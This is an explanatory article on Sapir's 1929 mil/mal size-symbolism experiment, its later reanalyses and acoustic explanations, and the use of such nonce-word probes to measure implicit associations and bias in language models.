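# Nonce-word probes of implicit associations in language models: Sapir's mil/mal test and its limits

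## What a nonce-word probe is and what it is meant to show

A nonce-word probe is a test in which a person or a computer model judges made-up words. Linguists and psychologists use these words to find out what people associate with particular sounds and letters. In recent years, researchers have put the same questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The best-known version comes from *A Study in Phonetic Symbolism* by the American linguist Edward Sapir (1929). Participants are told that "mil" and "mal" both mean "table" in an unfamiliar language, one referring to a large table and the other to a small one, and are asked which word means the large table.

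Most people choose "mal". They cannot have learned this from the language, because the language is invented. The two words have the same meaning and differ only in their vowel, so the choice must depend on the vowel or on something it brings to mind. People tend to judge some sounds or letters, such as "a", as fitting larger things than others, such as "i". Linguists call this size symbolism (or magnitude symbolism).

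### The parts of the test

A nonce word is a made-up string with no dictionary meaning. "Mil" and "mal" serve as nonce words here, although "mil" is an imperfect one because English dictionaries list it as a unit of length, a thousandth of an inch. The two words form a minimal pair, meaning they differ in a single sound or letter. The part they share, m_l, is called the carrier. If a researcher compared "mil" with "grondal", a preference for the second as the larger thing could come from its length, its consonants or its likeness to "grand". Using the same carrier for both words rules out those explanations.

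A researcher can then change the carrier and see whether the preference survives. *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear* (2024), which gave sound-symbolism tests to AI models that handle both text and images, points out that "mil" can recall millilitres and "mal" can recall badness, as in "malpractice". The study therefore added pairs such as Dil/Dal, Zil/Zal and Beel/Baal. Some of these also have meanings, since dal is a lentil dish and Baal an ancient god. A short made-up string may already mean something or resemble a word that does, and that meaning may affect a reader's or a model's judgment.

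Phoneticians describe vowels by where the tongue sits. The "i" of "machine" is a high front vowel because the tongue is high in the mouth and pushed forward. The "a" of "father" is a low vowel, with the jaw more open and the tongue lower and further back. The "u" of "rule" is high and back. The "e" of "bed" and the "o" of "note" lie between high and low, with "e" at the front and "o" at the back. "Mil" and "mal" therefore differ both in tongue height and in how far forward the tongue sits. This pair alone cannot show which difference matters, so a fuller test needs more vowels.

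Researchers have also long used nonce words to test grammar. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a drawing of a creature called a "wug", then a drawing of two, and took the answer "wugs" as evidence that they could apply the plural rule to a word they had never heard. The size test differs from Berko's in that it measures a leaning and has no right answer, since neither "mil" nor "mal" is the correct name for a large table.

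### Why put the question to a language model

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. Its developer then trains it further to answer people the way the developer wants. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company's models ought to behave. OpenAI writes in it that it trains its models to follow the document's principles, but that the models in use do not yet fully do so. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a comparable document for the Claude models. Anthropic accepts in it that the company inevitably shapes Claude's personality and self-perception, and treats as uncertain whether Claude's reports about itself match what happens inside the network.

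This makes open questions a poor tool for some purposes. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the subject, gives the example "Are men better at leadership?" A model may well reject the premise and warn against gender bias. That reply is a stated answer, the answer a model gives when someone asks it openly about a subject, and training may have shaped it directly. A researcher can learn something about the training from it, but much less about whether the model, trained on millions of sentences about leaders, links leadership with men. Such a link is an implicit association if it shows in the model's judgments even though nobody asked about it and the model never stated it.

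A model can avoid stereotypes when questioned directly and still show them in how it associates words. The standard demonstration is *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, an existing test of social bias. When a question did not contain enough information to single out a person, GPT-4 correctly declined to pick one 98% of the time. They then gave it a task adapted from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people sort words into paired categories. A model has no useful reaction time, so in the adapted task it writes one of two labels after each word in a list. In one run, GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. Across eight models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested appeared in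 the sorting.

In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in a different kind of task. They gave models a story about two people and asked a question it didn't answer, such as which of them had trouble remembering things. One version of the story named the groups ("an old man"), and the other only hinted at them ("Person A has wrinkles"). On a scale from 0 (unbiased) to 1 (fully stereotyped), eight models with publicly available weights averaged 0.05 when the story named the group and 0.31 when it hinted. Irrelevant details, such as a blue pen, produced hardly any unfounded answers, so the format alone does not explain the gap. Part of it may still come from models treating the wrinkles as a clue that the questioner wanted them to use.

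Not every model shows this gap. Three commercial models in the same study often guessed when they should have abstained, but their guesses leaned only slightly toward the stereotype, and two of the three had lower bias scores with hints than with names. Cohen and Kincaid (2026) report a similar spread in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*. Their models had to match words such as career terms to one of two pairings, some stereotyped ("male + career") and some reversed. Reversing the pairing lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on gender and career by about 8.6 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 1.7, and GPT-5's by a negligible 0.4.

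A result near zero is hard to interpret because, as Cohen and Kincaid note, uniform answers may mean that a model lacks the association or that its training suppresses the expression of it. Indirect tests of social bias still use real words and recognisable people. "Black", "Julia" and "wrinkles" all point to subjects on which developers have trained their models to be careful, and a capable model may recognise the subject even when the question is indirect. Nonce words such as "mal" are attractive because they point to no such subject, and it seems very unlikely that any developer has trained a model to give balanced answers about the sizes of imaginary tables.

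*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) provides some evidence that this difference between subjects is real. Apsel and Jones ran the sorting task with and without "reasoning", a mode in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. On social stereotypes, where a score of 0 again means no leaning, reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.41, although these are separate models and may differ in other ways. Scores for Gemini and Llama models barely changed.

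The researchers then repeated the task with ordinary verbs. "Cause" is a neutral word that tends to occur near unpleasant ones such as "damage" and "illness", while "restore" tends to occur near "health" and "peace". The models' open ratings of the two kinds of verb did not reliably differ. In the sorting task, however, the models tended to match verbs like "restore" with pleasant words, and reasoning did not significantly change this. The test used only eight verbs, too few to establish that the open ratings were equal, but the pattern fits the idea that deliberate correction changes only associations that society disapproves of. If so, correction should not change a size judgment about "mil" and "mal".

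A nonce-word probe shows a pattern in a model's responses, which should not be taken as a real opinion that the model's stated answer conceals. Psychologists dispute that reading even for people. Apsel and Jones describe an older view, that implicit tests uncover attitudes people will not or cannot express, and a newer one, that the tests reflect which things have often occurred together in a person's surroundings, whatever that person believes. For language models, Cohen and Kincaid take the more cautious line and treat their results as patterns in responses, without attributing attitudes or beliefs to the model. That is enough for the mil/mal test, because we can ask where a model's leaning toward "mal" came from without supposing that the model holds a view about vowels.

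A second reason for the experiment is that a model trained only on text has never heard or pronounced anything. Size symbolism in people seems to involve hearing and speaking, and no written test can remove these, because people who read silently may still sound the words out in their heads. Kowalczyk (2026), in *Magnitude symbolism without sound*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, starts from this difference and tests three language models for size symbolism. Kowalczyk reasons that if such a model shows the human pattern, that could serve as an argument that the pattern can be acquired without auditory experience. However, people who can hear wrote most of the training text, and they may have left traces of their own size symbolism in it. A model's success would therefore show that the pattern is present in writing, but not that people learn it from writing.

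### What a model's preference consists of

A person taking the test says "mal" or points to a table. A language model produces more detailed output, and most of the studies that follow depend on that detail.

Software cuts text into tokens before the model processes it, so the model does not read letters or sounds as a person does. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. A common word such as "table" is usually one token, while an invented word such as "zil" may be split into two, perhaps "z" and "il". At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A chatbot normally displays only the token that was picked, but for some models researchers can also see the probabilities.

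Suppose the question ends with an instruction to answer with one of the two words, and suppose, for simplicity, that each word is a single token. The model might give "mal" a probability of 0.60 and "mil" 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over openings such as "The" or "Neither". Counting only the two permitted answers, the preference for "mal" is

P(mal) / (P(mal) + P(mil)) = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

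A value of 0.5 would mean no preference. The probability shows weak leanings that a bare answer would hide. A model at 0.55 and a model at 0.95 would both print "mal" if each simply picked the likelier word, yet the second has a far stronger leaning. Kowalczyk extracted log probabilities to capture differences too small to change the printed answer. The 0.75 describes one model's response to one wording of the question, not the share of people who chose "mal", and another wording may give a different number.

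### Which regularity produced the answer

A text-only model learns everything from regularities in text, so an association between "a" and largeness, if the model has one, is itself a statistical regularity. It is therefore not useful to ask whether the model's preference reflects a genuine association or mere statistics, and if the newer view of implicit tests is right, the distinction is not clean for people either. A more exact question is which regularity produced the answer. The model might have picked up a broad tendency for certain letters to appear in words for large things, it might be responding to one familiar word that resembles "mal", or it might be repeating what linguists have written about Sapir's experiment. All three would lead it to choose the same table, but they predict different results when the researcher changes the carrier, the vowels or the question.

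## Sapir's experiment of 1929 and Newman's follow-up

Sapir wanted to know whether some vowels and consonants sound larger to people than others, regardless of the real words they know those sounds from. He ran three series of experiments, each with a different design. The first series used "mil" and "mal" as names for two tables, but the percentages that later writers attach to this example come from the second.

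### Sixty pairs with a single contrast

In the first series Sapir tested only the difference between "a", as in German "Mann", and "i", as in French "fini". He pronounced 60 minimal pairs, such as "mal" and "mil", both meaning "table", and asked which word named the larger thing. Half the pairs used only English sounds, and the other half also contained foreign ones. If listeners relied on resemblance to English words, the foreign sounds should have made the task harder and weakened the preference for "a".

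The preference did not weaken for one subject, whom Sapir calls IK. IK gave "a" the larger meaning in 22 of 27 scored pairs in the first half and 21 of 26 in the second, or 81% in each. Someone choosing at random would do so in 22 or more of 27 pairs only about once in 1,300 attempts.

Sapir nevertheless distrusted this design. Every pair contrasted the same two vowels, and subjects noticed. A subject who had decided that "a" went with the larger object could repeat that answer for the rest of the session, whatever they felt about each new word. The coin-toss calculation assumes 27 separate decisions, but IK may have made only one or two. This could also explain why the foreign sounds made no difference, since a person following a rule about vowels can ignore the consonants. Researchers who ask a language model many such questions in one conversation face the same problem.

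### A hundred mixed pairs

For the second series, Sapir drew up 100 pairs that mixed many contrasts. Only four tested "a" against "i", which made the pattern harder to spot. About 500 people took part, many of them schoolchildren.

In every group, most answers made "a" the larger vowel. The share ranged from about 75% to about 96%, and was 83% among the 124 fifteen-year-olds, one of the bigger groups. Some groups were tiny, including one of seven Chinese subjects and one of eight adults who taught English. Seven people answering four questions give at most 28 answers, so changing a single answer moves the group's percentage by more than three points. The Chinese subjects are interesting because their first language was not English, but they were too few to settle anything and may well have known English too.

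Sapir also compared vowels that lie between "a" and "i", using five in all: a, ä (the vowel of "hat"), ɛ ("met"), e (French "été") and i. If the feeling of size depends on the sound itself, it should grow stronger as two vowels become less alike. Sapir gave his data to Stanley Newman of the University of Chicago, whose 1933 paper *Further Experiments in Phonetic Symbolism* has the fullest figures, covering the whole collection. On average, respondents judged "a" larger than ä in 58% of answers, larger than ɛ in 77%, larger than e in 72%, and larger than i in 81%.

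The figure for e does not fit the pattern. Because e is closer to i than ɛ is, subjects should have chosen "a" as the larger more often against e than against ɛ, but they chose it less often. Sapir noticed this and attributed it to English pronunciation. English has no pure e of the French kind, and English speakers tend to turn it into the long, gliding vowel of "late". If a long vowel suggests a large object, this would make e seem bigger than its place in the series predicts. The explanation is plausible, but Sapir offered it after seeing the result, and the second series did not test it.

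Mixing the pairs reduced the consistency problem but did not remove it. Most of the comparisons among these five vowels pointed the same way, so an attentive subject could still have worked out a general rule, such as that the more open vowel names the bigger thing. But such a rule would give the same answer for "a" against ä as for "a" against i, and the results were 58% and 81% respectively. This gap suggests that many people were judging the individual pairs.

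### Free description

In the third series Sapir dropped the two-way choice. He gave subjects a nonce word with a meaning, such as "mila" for a brook, then changed the word and asked what each new form suggested. Subjects could name any difference that occurred to them, whether or not it involved size. Free descriptions can reveal associations the researcher never thought to ask about, but they are harder to count. The evidence later writers cite comes almost entirely from the second series.

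### How the experiment is usually retold

In the popular version, given in Futility Closet's *Sound and Sense* (2018), Sapir told 500 subjects that one of the words "mal" and "mil" meant a large table and the other a small one, and 80% said that "mal" was the large one. Cuskley's doctoral thesis, *Shared cross-modal associations and the emergence of the lexicon* (2012), reports that 80% of over 400 participants matched "mal" with large objects. It adds that they matched the words with pictures, such as a photograph of a large or small table.

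These accounts merge two experiments. "Mal" and "mil" illustrate the first series, in which Sapir used one contrast throughout. The large sample comes from the second, where each percentage for "a" against "i" averages the responses to four different pairs, so there was no count of 500 responses to "mal" and "mil". The photographs also seem to be a later addition, since Newman describes an investigator pronouncing the words and announcing a meaning while subjects tick numbers on a sheet.

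Because of this difference, there is no human figure from 1929 to compare with a language model's preference for "mal" over "mil". The proper comparison would use an average over several carriers, which would also be less affected by words that resemble any one pair.

An average of 80% could arise if 60% of subjects always chose "a" and the other 40% guessed, or if every subject chose "a" four times out of five. The average therefore doesn't show what share of people have the association. Sapir remarked that people differed a good deal in their sensitivity to such contrasts, which makes it unlikely that every subject favored "a" equally.

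### Newman's scale of vowel size

In his first experiment, Newman applied a new statistical analysis to answers that Sapir had collected. Sapir had already published a preliminary analysis of some of those answers, so the agreement between the two papers is not an independent replication. Popular accounts describe Newman's work as an extension of Sapir's that came four years later, which is only partly right for this experiment.

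The collection covered 606 people. Newman set aside the sheets of 12 Chinese students for later work and divided the other 594 people into three age groups: 223 aged 9 to 13, 218 aged 14 or 15, and 153 aged 16 or over. Each contrast appeared two to five times among the 100 pairs. The first 40 pairs named objects, the next ten named the activity of an adult or a child, and others named qualities. Newman found that the kind of meaning had no apparent effect.

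He then turned the percentages into a scale, using a method that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone had developed for measuring preferences. The method assumes that a vowel's felt size varies from moment to moment around a typical value, following a normal curve. If 50% of people choose one vowel over another, the two have the same typical size. The further the percentage is from 50%, the further apart they are on the scale.

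The step from i to e in the youngest group shows how this works. In that group, 32.2% of answers made i larger than e. On a normal curve, 32.2% of the area lies below the point −0.46, so i receives a score of −0.46 against e, and e receives +0.46 against i. Newman also used the comparisons of each vowel with ɛ and with a:

| Compared with | Score of i | Score of e |
|---|---|---|
| i | 0.00 | +0.46 |
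| e | −0.46 | 0.00 |
| ɛ | −0.70 | −0.16 |
| a | −0.85 | −0.65 |
| Sum | −2.01 | −0.35 |

The sums differ by 1.66, which is an average of 0.415 for each of the four rows. Newman multiplied this by the square root of 2, because a comparison involves the moment-to-moment variation of two vowels and he wanted to express distances in terms of the variation of one:

0.415 × √2 = 0.587.

In the youngest group, e therefore lies 0.587 units above i. Adding up the steps between neighbouring vowels gives the whole scale. For all three groups together, Newman obtained these positions:

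| Vowel | As in | Position |
|---|---|---|
| i | French "fini" | 0.00 |
| e | French "été" | 0.66 |
| ɛ | "met" | 0.84 |
| ä | "hat" | 1.49 |
| a | German "Mann" | 1.71 |
| u | "put" | 1.71 |
| ɔ | French "note" | 2.10 |
| o | French "tôt" | 2.11 |

Newman could check the scale by using its distances to predict the answers. The distance of 0.415 between i and e predicts that 33.9% of answers in the youngest group would make i larger than e, and 32.2% did. Across all the comparisons in the combined data, prediction and observation differed by an average of 3.3 percentage points. A single line from small to large thus describes the group's answers fairly well. The youngest children separated the vowels a little less sharply and less consistently than the others, but put them in almost the same order.

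On Newman's scale, lower vowels are judged larger among the front vowels in the upper part of the table, where the tongue sinks step by step from "fini" to "hat", but this pattern fails for the back vowels. The tongue is much higher in "put" than in "Mann", yet the two vowels share a position, and o, which is also higher than a, lies above both. Cuskley's description of the result, that people judge the lower of two vowels to be larger, is a common simplification that omits this exception. People chose u over i in 83% of answers, slightly more often than they chose a over i, so a test with "mil" and "mul" might have worked as well as the one with "mil" and "mal".

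Newman concluded that the most important properties were how far back in the mouth the tongue sits and the pitch of a vowel's characteristic resonance, which is highest for i. He thought the size of the mouth cavity mattered less. All three change together among front vowels, so researchers can separate them only with back vowels.

Koriat and Levy (1977), in *The Symbolic Implications of Vowels and of Their Orthographic Representations*, report a preliminary study that found a similar order among Hebrew speakers. The 85 participants ranked nonce words by size. On a scale from 1 (smallest) to 5, the average ranks were 1.92 for i, 2.22 for e, 3.22 for a, 3.82 for u and 3.84 for o. This result is better evidence for the order than Newman's reanalysis of Sapir's data because it comes from new participants with a different first language.

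### Vowel length and the rest of the word

Newman collected fresh data for his second experiment, in which 141 undergraduates at the University of Chicago judged 113 pairs. He now used only English sounds, nine vowels and 15 consonants, and presented each contrast once. The vowel of "fit" was the smallest, at 0, followed by those of "seize" at 0.27, "rate" at 1.04 and "father" at 1.65. The high score for "rate" gives some support to Sapir's guess about e, because English speakers tend to substitute this long, gliding vowel for e.

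Newman was surprised that the vowel in "seize" sounded larger than the one in "fit". The tongue is higher and further forward in "seize", so its vowel should have sounded smaller. Newman found it hard to avoid the conclusion that it sounded larger because it lasts longer.

His own figures weaken the conclusion. When the 141 subjects heard the two vowels contrasted directly, only 45.6% chose the long one as larger, which is too close to an even split to show a preference either way. The long vowel ranked higher on the scale because it did better than the short one in comparisons with several other vowels, such as those of "right" and "father". Length may well contribute to felt size, but this experiment does not isolate its effect, because the vowels of "fit" and "seize" differ in quality as well as duration.

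Newman's experiment provides stronger evidence that the rest of the word matters. To hold his subjects' attention, he varied the number of syllables, the stress and the place of the contrasted sound. A vowel seemed about 0.55 units larger in a stressed final syllable than in an unstressed one, roughly twice the distance between the vowels of "fit" and "seize". Subjects also tended to judge voiced consonants such as "d" and "g", for which the vocal cords vibrate, as larger than their voiceless partners "t" and "k". An effect found with one carrier may therefore be weaker with another.

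Most of the same students (136) also chose the darker word in each pair. For consonants, their answers about darkness did not match their answers about size. They judged sounds made at the back of the mouth, such as "k" and "g", to be large but bright, and "t" and "d" to be small but dark. The answers should have matched if the students had been reporting one general impression of weight or gloom, so size judgments seem to have some content of their own.

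### What the forced choice contributes

Sapir, in his second series, and Newman, in his experiments, told people to judge size and gave them two words to choose from, so the results leave open whether anyone would connect vowels with size without that instruction. The psychologists Madison Bentley and Edith Varon investigated this in 1933 as a check on Sapir and Newman. Fox (1935) summarises Bentley and Varon's four experiments in *An Experimental Study of Naming*.

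Bentley and Varon began by asking people to say whatever a nonce sound brought to mind. The replies contained no sign of size. They then asked how well single sounds fitted categories such as size, angularity or foolishness, and people reported some connection in 450 of 1,500 cases. In a third experiment, people heard two sounds and could say that neither fitted the category better. They saw some relation in 165 of 300 pairs, but a very marked one in only seven, and their comments suggested that they were usually straining to find it. In the last experiment, the only one that resembled Sapir's, twenty-six people had to say which of two sounds that differed only in their vowel stood for something like a larger table. They favoured the a-type vowel over i by about four to one.

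Four to one is 80%, close to the figure in the larger studies. Bentley and Varon thought that sounds differ in orderly ways that people can use to represent size when an experimenter makes them do it, but that the sounds do not themselves mean large or small. Their samples were small, and a feeling may be real even if it doesn't come to mind unprompted. Still, their results rule out reading the 1929 percentages to mean that hearing "mal" makes most people think of something large.

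Cuskley adds that the two-way choice reveals the purpose of the experiment, because the two words differ only in their vowel and the two objects differ only in size. The format also means that a person who calls the large table "mal" has thereby called the small one "mil", so the researcher cannot tell whether "a" seemed large, "i" seemed small, or both.

To avoid these problems, Cuskley replaced the words with a slider that adjusted a synthetic vowel. Visitors to a science festival saw ten shapes of different sizes, one at a time, and moved the slider until the vowel seemed to suit each shape. Across the 167 people in the analysis, the correlation between shape size and vowel setting was close to zero (−0.03). Cuskley is cautious about this result because average settings stayed near the middle of the slider for every shape, and the task may have been too abstract or the sounds too odd.

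Another reason for caution is that the slider changed only the resonance that corresponds to tongue height. It held the resonance that distinguishes front from back vowels at a middle value of 1,400 hertz, whereas Cuskley gives about 2,300 hertz for a real i. If Newman was right that the distance from front to back matters a great deal, the slider left out much of the difference between "mil" and "mal". A third study, by Thompson and Estes in 2011, suggests that the effect can persist in a less obvious task. For each of five sizes of figure, people chose a name from five nonce words, and they picked names with more "large" sounds for the larger figures. However, Thompson and Estes counted vowels and consonants together, so their result does not measure the effect of vowels alone.

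### Word associations and Roget's Thesaurus

Sapir accepted that a resemblance to a real word could influence particular answers, but he did not think it could explain results so regular across many pairs and groups. He concluded that there was a separate psychological factor, which he called phonetic symbolism. He was less certain of its cause, but suspected the sound of the vowels or the movements that produce them.

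Newman went further and said that word associations do not produce these judgments. His main evidence was a count of English words. He took almost 500 words from the entries under Greatness, Smallness, Size and Littleness in Roget's *Thesaurus*, which groups words by meaning. Eleven judges marked those that did not mean large or small, and Newman kept the words that a majority accepted. He then assigned each sound in these words its value from his experiments and averaged the values for each list.

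If English used size symbolism, its words for large things would contain "larger" sounds. Newman divided the average sound size on his scale for large words by the average for small words, so a ratio above 1 would fit the prediction. He obtained 1.08 for long vowels and diphthongs, 1.06 for consonants and 0.97 for short vowels. The last ratio is contrary to the prediction, and he considered the other two negligible. Some familiar words don't fit the pattern, such as "big", which has one of the smallest vowels, and "small", which has one of the largest.

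However, the ratios are a poor measure because Newman's scales have no natural zero. He assigned 0 to whichever sound came out smallest. If he had started the consonant scale at 1 instead, the ratio of 1.06 would have become 1.03 for the same words. Differences are safer to interpret. For short vowels, the two lists' averages differ by only 0.036 units, compared with 1.71 units between i and a, so the averages are close. But Newman did not calculate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

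An average over such lists can also hide a pattern. The large words include "immense", "incredible" and "intense", which begin with a short "i" from a prefix unrelated to size. The count gives that "i" the same weight as the one in "thin". It also doesn't account for how often people use a word, and a rare word such as "pigwidgeon" contributes more sounds than "small" does. A listener's associations might depend on a few common words that hardly affect the average.

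Newman also argued that the scale was too regular to have come from something as haphazard as word association, and that its order followed physical properties of the vowels, which English vocabulary was very unlikely to do. Neither argument rules out learning. Nearly all his subjects were English speakers who knew many of the same words, and shared experience can produce agreement as readily as shared hearing can. Even the youngest were nine, old enough to have learned associations from the language. The match with physical properties is better evidence for a cause in hearing or speaking, but it would also appear if speakers had long favoured certain sounds for certain meanings and left a faint trace of this in the language.

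Fox's own experiment shows that people readily bring real words into such tasks. Five observers chose names for 14 meaningless drawings from lists of nonce words and explained each choice. In 24 of the 70 reports, the explanation involved a familiar word or object. One observer picked "honaxov" for a figure that looked like a honeycomb, and another connected "kiwagum" with "wigwam". The proportion does not carry over to Sapir's test, because these observers were naming drawings and their lists were not minimal pairs. Sapir's averages over several carriers would dilute such chance resemblances, unless the look-alike words all favoured the same vowel.

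Newman's count did not settle whether English as a whole uses different vowels in its words for large and small. Koriat and Levy note that later researchers re-examined his word lists and found that high and low vowels are distributed differently between the two groups.

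## Why people hear size in vowels, and whether English vocabulary shows it

Sapir suspected that size symbolism comes from the sound of vowels or from the movements that produce them. Psychologists have since proposed many other causes, which *Five mechanisms of sound symbolic association* (Sidhu and Pexman, 2018) sorts into five groups. Certain sounds and sizes may occur together in the world, or share some property. The brain may code them similarly. People may inherit the association, or pick it up from patterns in their language. The last explanation applies most directly to a model that learns only from text, since the other four depend on how "i" and "a" differ physically.

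### How "i" and "a" differ as sounds

A speaker makes a vowel by vibrating the vocal folds in the larynx, and the rate of vibration determines the pitch. The sound passes through the throat and mouth, which amplify some frequencies more than others. Phoneticians call the amplified bands formants and number them F1, F2 and so on, from the lowest up. Listeners recognise a vowel mainly by its formants, so a singer can change from "a" to "i" on the same note.

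F1 rises as the jaw opens and the tongue drops, and F2 rises as the tongue moves forward. In a typical man's voice, F1 and F2 are roughly 270 and 2,300 hertz for "i", and 730 and 1,100 hertz for "a". Changing "i" to "a" raises F1, lowers F2 and narrows the gap between them from about 2,000 hertz to less than 400.

High vowels such as "i" also tend to have a slightly higher pitch in many languages, perhaps because the raised tongue pulls on the larynx and tightens the vocal folds, as *Sound-Action Symbolism* explains. Any of these differences might suggest size, and so might the wider opening of the mouth for "a".

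### Five explanations

Small objects tend to resonate at higher frequencies than large ones. People who have heard many such sounds may come to associate high frequencies with small sources, and so associate "i", which has a high F2, with small size. People can learn such pairings within hours. In a 2007 experiment by Ernst, participants handled objects whose stiffness and brightness varied together and came to treat the two as linked. When Sidhu and Pexman wrote their review, however, nobody had shown that a link learned this way carries over to speech sounds, which have many features at once.

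Some explanations rely on a property that the vowel and the object share. Sapir, for example, proposed that "i" suggests a small object because the space inside the mouth is small when we say it. But in Bahnar, a language of Vietnam, high vowels such as "i" go with large things. The linguist Gérard Diffloth suggested that Bahnar speakers attend to the space the tongue fills, which is larger for high vowels, rather than the space it leaves empty. If the shape of the mouth can explain either association, we still need a reason why most people attend to the empty space.

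The shared property might also be an impression, since high-pitched sounds and small things both strike people as bright, sharp and quick. In 1977, French used this idea to predict that "i" should seem cold, because coldness gives a similar impression to smallness. His participants did rate nonce words with "i" as the coldest. A successful new prediction is better evidence than an explanation fitted to known results, but it doesn't explain how vowels acquired these impressions.

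Some researchers look for the cause in the brain, where one system may represent amounts of every kind, such as loudness and brightness. This idea had not been extended to vowels by 2018. Another proposal is that mouth and hand movements are connected. Vainio and colleagues found that people pinched faster with thumb and forefinger while saying "i", and gripped faster with the whole hand while saying "a". Seeing a small object might prepare a person to pinch it and, through the same connection, to say "i". But in a follow-up experiment, people were no faster to say "i" in response to a small target.

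People may learn the association from language itself. Many English words that begin with "gl", such as "glint" and "glow", relate to light, and people asked to invent a word for something bright often use "gl". Sidhu and Pexman don't count such cases as sound symbolism, a term they reserve for associations that arise from the sounds themselves. They think language more often modifies these associations than creates them. They find the evidence too limited to identify the cause, and expect several mechanisms to contribute.

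### The frequency code

The best-known theory of an inherited association is the linguist John Ohala's frequency code. Many animals use low-pitched calls to threaten and high-pitched calls to show submission. Ohala argued that a low call makes an animal seem large, and that humans have inherited the same sensitivity and apply it to vowels. His evidence included the drop in boys' voices at puberty, when males begin to compete for mates. He reasoned that a change in anatomy with such drawbacks would have been worthwhile only if listeners were already disposed to hear low voices as large. He accepted that the code might need some experience after birth to develop fully, so people may inherit a readiness to learn the association rather than the association itself.

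One problem is that pitch is often a poor guide to body size among animals of the same species. In rhesus macaques, Fitch found in 1997 that the spacing of the formants may be a better one. The physics of a simple tube shows why. The throat and mouth act roughly like a tube closed at one end, which resonates at the frequencies

F_n = (2n − 1)c / 4L,

where c is the speed of sound, L is the length of the tube and n is the number of the resonance. Neighbouring resonances are c/2L apart. With c at 350 metres per second, a tube 17.5 centimetres long resonates at 500, 1,500 and 2,500 hertz. A tube twice as long resonates at 250, 750 and 1,250 hertz, so the gaps are half as wide. Larger animals usually have longer vocal tracts, and therefore more closely spaced formants.

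A speaker's vocal tract stays about the same length for "i" and "a", but the first two formants (F1 and F2) are much closer together for "a", as they would be if a larger animal had made the sound. This also helps explain why Newman found that the vowel of "put" seems as large as "a", even though the tongue is higher. Its F2 is low, so F1 and F2 are again close together.

### Which cues listeners use

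*What drives sound symbolism?* (Knoeferle, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined which acoustic cues predict people's judgments of size. Thirty participants heard 100 consonant-vowel syllables and rated the size that matched each one on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then related these ratings to the measured properties of the vowels.

Ratings rose by 0.08 points for each standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of F1, and fell by 0.15 points for each standard deviation of F2. F1 also had a stronger effect when F2 was low, which the model expresses as −0.07 times the product of the two values. For a vowel like "a", with F1 one standard deviation above average and F2 one below, the predicted change is

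0.08 + 0.15 + 0.07 = +0.30.

For a vowel like "i", with the values reversed, it is

−0.08 − 0.15 + 0.07 = −0.16.

The difference is 0.46 points on a five-point scale. Consonants could matter more, since syllables starting with a voiceless stop such as "t" scored 0.86 points lower than those starting with a glide such as "w". Longer vowels also received higher ratings, which supports Newman's guess about vowel length better than his own data did.

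The result for F1 counts against a simple version of the frequency code. If listeners took every low frequency as a sign of large size, a higher F1 should have made a vowel seem smaller, but it made the vowel seem larger. Formant spacing and the opening of the mouth are both consistent with this result. At one point in their discussion, Knoeferle and colleagues contradict their own statistics by stating the F1 finding in reverse and connecting it with the deeper sounds of large animals. They found no effect of pitch, but the speaker who recorded the syllables hardly varied her pitch, so the experiment was a weak test of it.

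### Evidence that vocabulary is not the only source

Four-month-old infants know hardly any words, yet they seem to connect vowels with size. *Phonological iconicity* describes a study by Peña and colleagues in which infants looked longer when front vowels accompanied small objects and back vowels accompanied large ones than when the pairing was reversed. Vocabulary is therefore an unlikely cause of the association in infants, but the association isn't necessarily innate, because they had already spent four months hearing people and objects.

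Adults with quite different vocabularies also show the effect. *Sound Symbolism in the Languages of Australia* (Haynie, Bowern and LaPalombara, 2014) describes an experiment in which speakers of Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean guessed the sizes of things from invented names. All four groups distinguished front from back vowels in their guesses.

In the broadest survey of real words, Blasi and colleagues (2016) compared words for 100 basic meanings across 4,298 languages and found that words for "small" tended to contain "i". According to Sidhu and Pexman's review, the survey's patterns did not seem to result from common ancestry or contact between neighbouring languages. Something that people share therefore probably leads languages to favour "i" in words for "small". But an English speaker who chooses "mal" might still have learned the association from English.

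Some animals also connect sound with size. Loconsole, Benavides-Varela and Regolin (2026), in *Matching sounds to shapes*, cite experiments in which chimpanzees, dogs and tortoises matched high-pitched sounds with smaller shapes and low-pitched sounds with larger ones, but these results concern pitch, not vowels.

Their own experiments, published in *Science*, concern shape. People in many cultures match the nonce word "bouba" with a rounded shape and "kiki" with a spiky one, and the researchers tested whether newly hatched chicks do the same. In the first experiment, 42 three-day-old chicks learned to walk around a panel for food and then chose between a round and a spiky panel while one of the words played. They chose the round panel in 66% of trials with "bouba" and 44% with "kiki". A separate group tested with silence or classical music chose it in 58%. In the second experiment, the researchers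 tested 40 chicks within a day of hatching, without training or reward. When "bouba" played, 80% went to the round shape first, compared with 25% when "kiki" played.

The chicks had no language, so at least one match between speech sounds and visual features can arise without it. It is less clear how far this applies to humans, because earlier tests of chimpanzees, gorillas and a bonobo found no such effect. Loconsole and colleagues attribute those results to the methods and to the apes' age and training.

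Research with deaf people also concerns shape. A team led by the psychologist Mutsumi Imai at Keio University asked deaf and hard-of-hearing participants how well words matched shapes. The project summary *Why linguistic symbols should and should not be arbitrary*, in KAKEN, a Japanese database of funded research, reports that even profoundly deaf participants judged the matches as hearing people did, provided they could move their tongues freely. This suggests they relied on how the words felt to pronounce.

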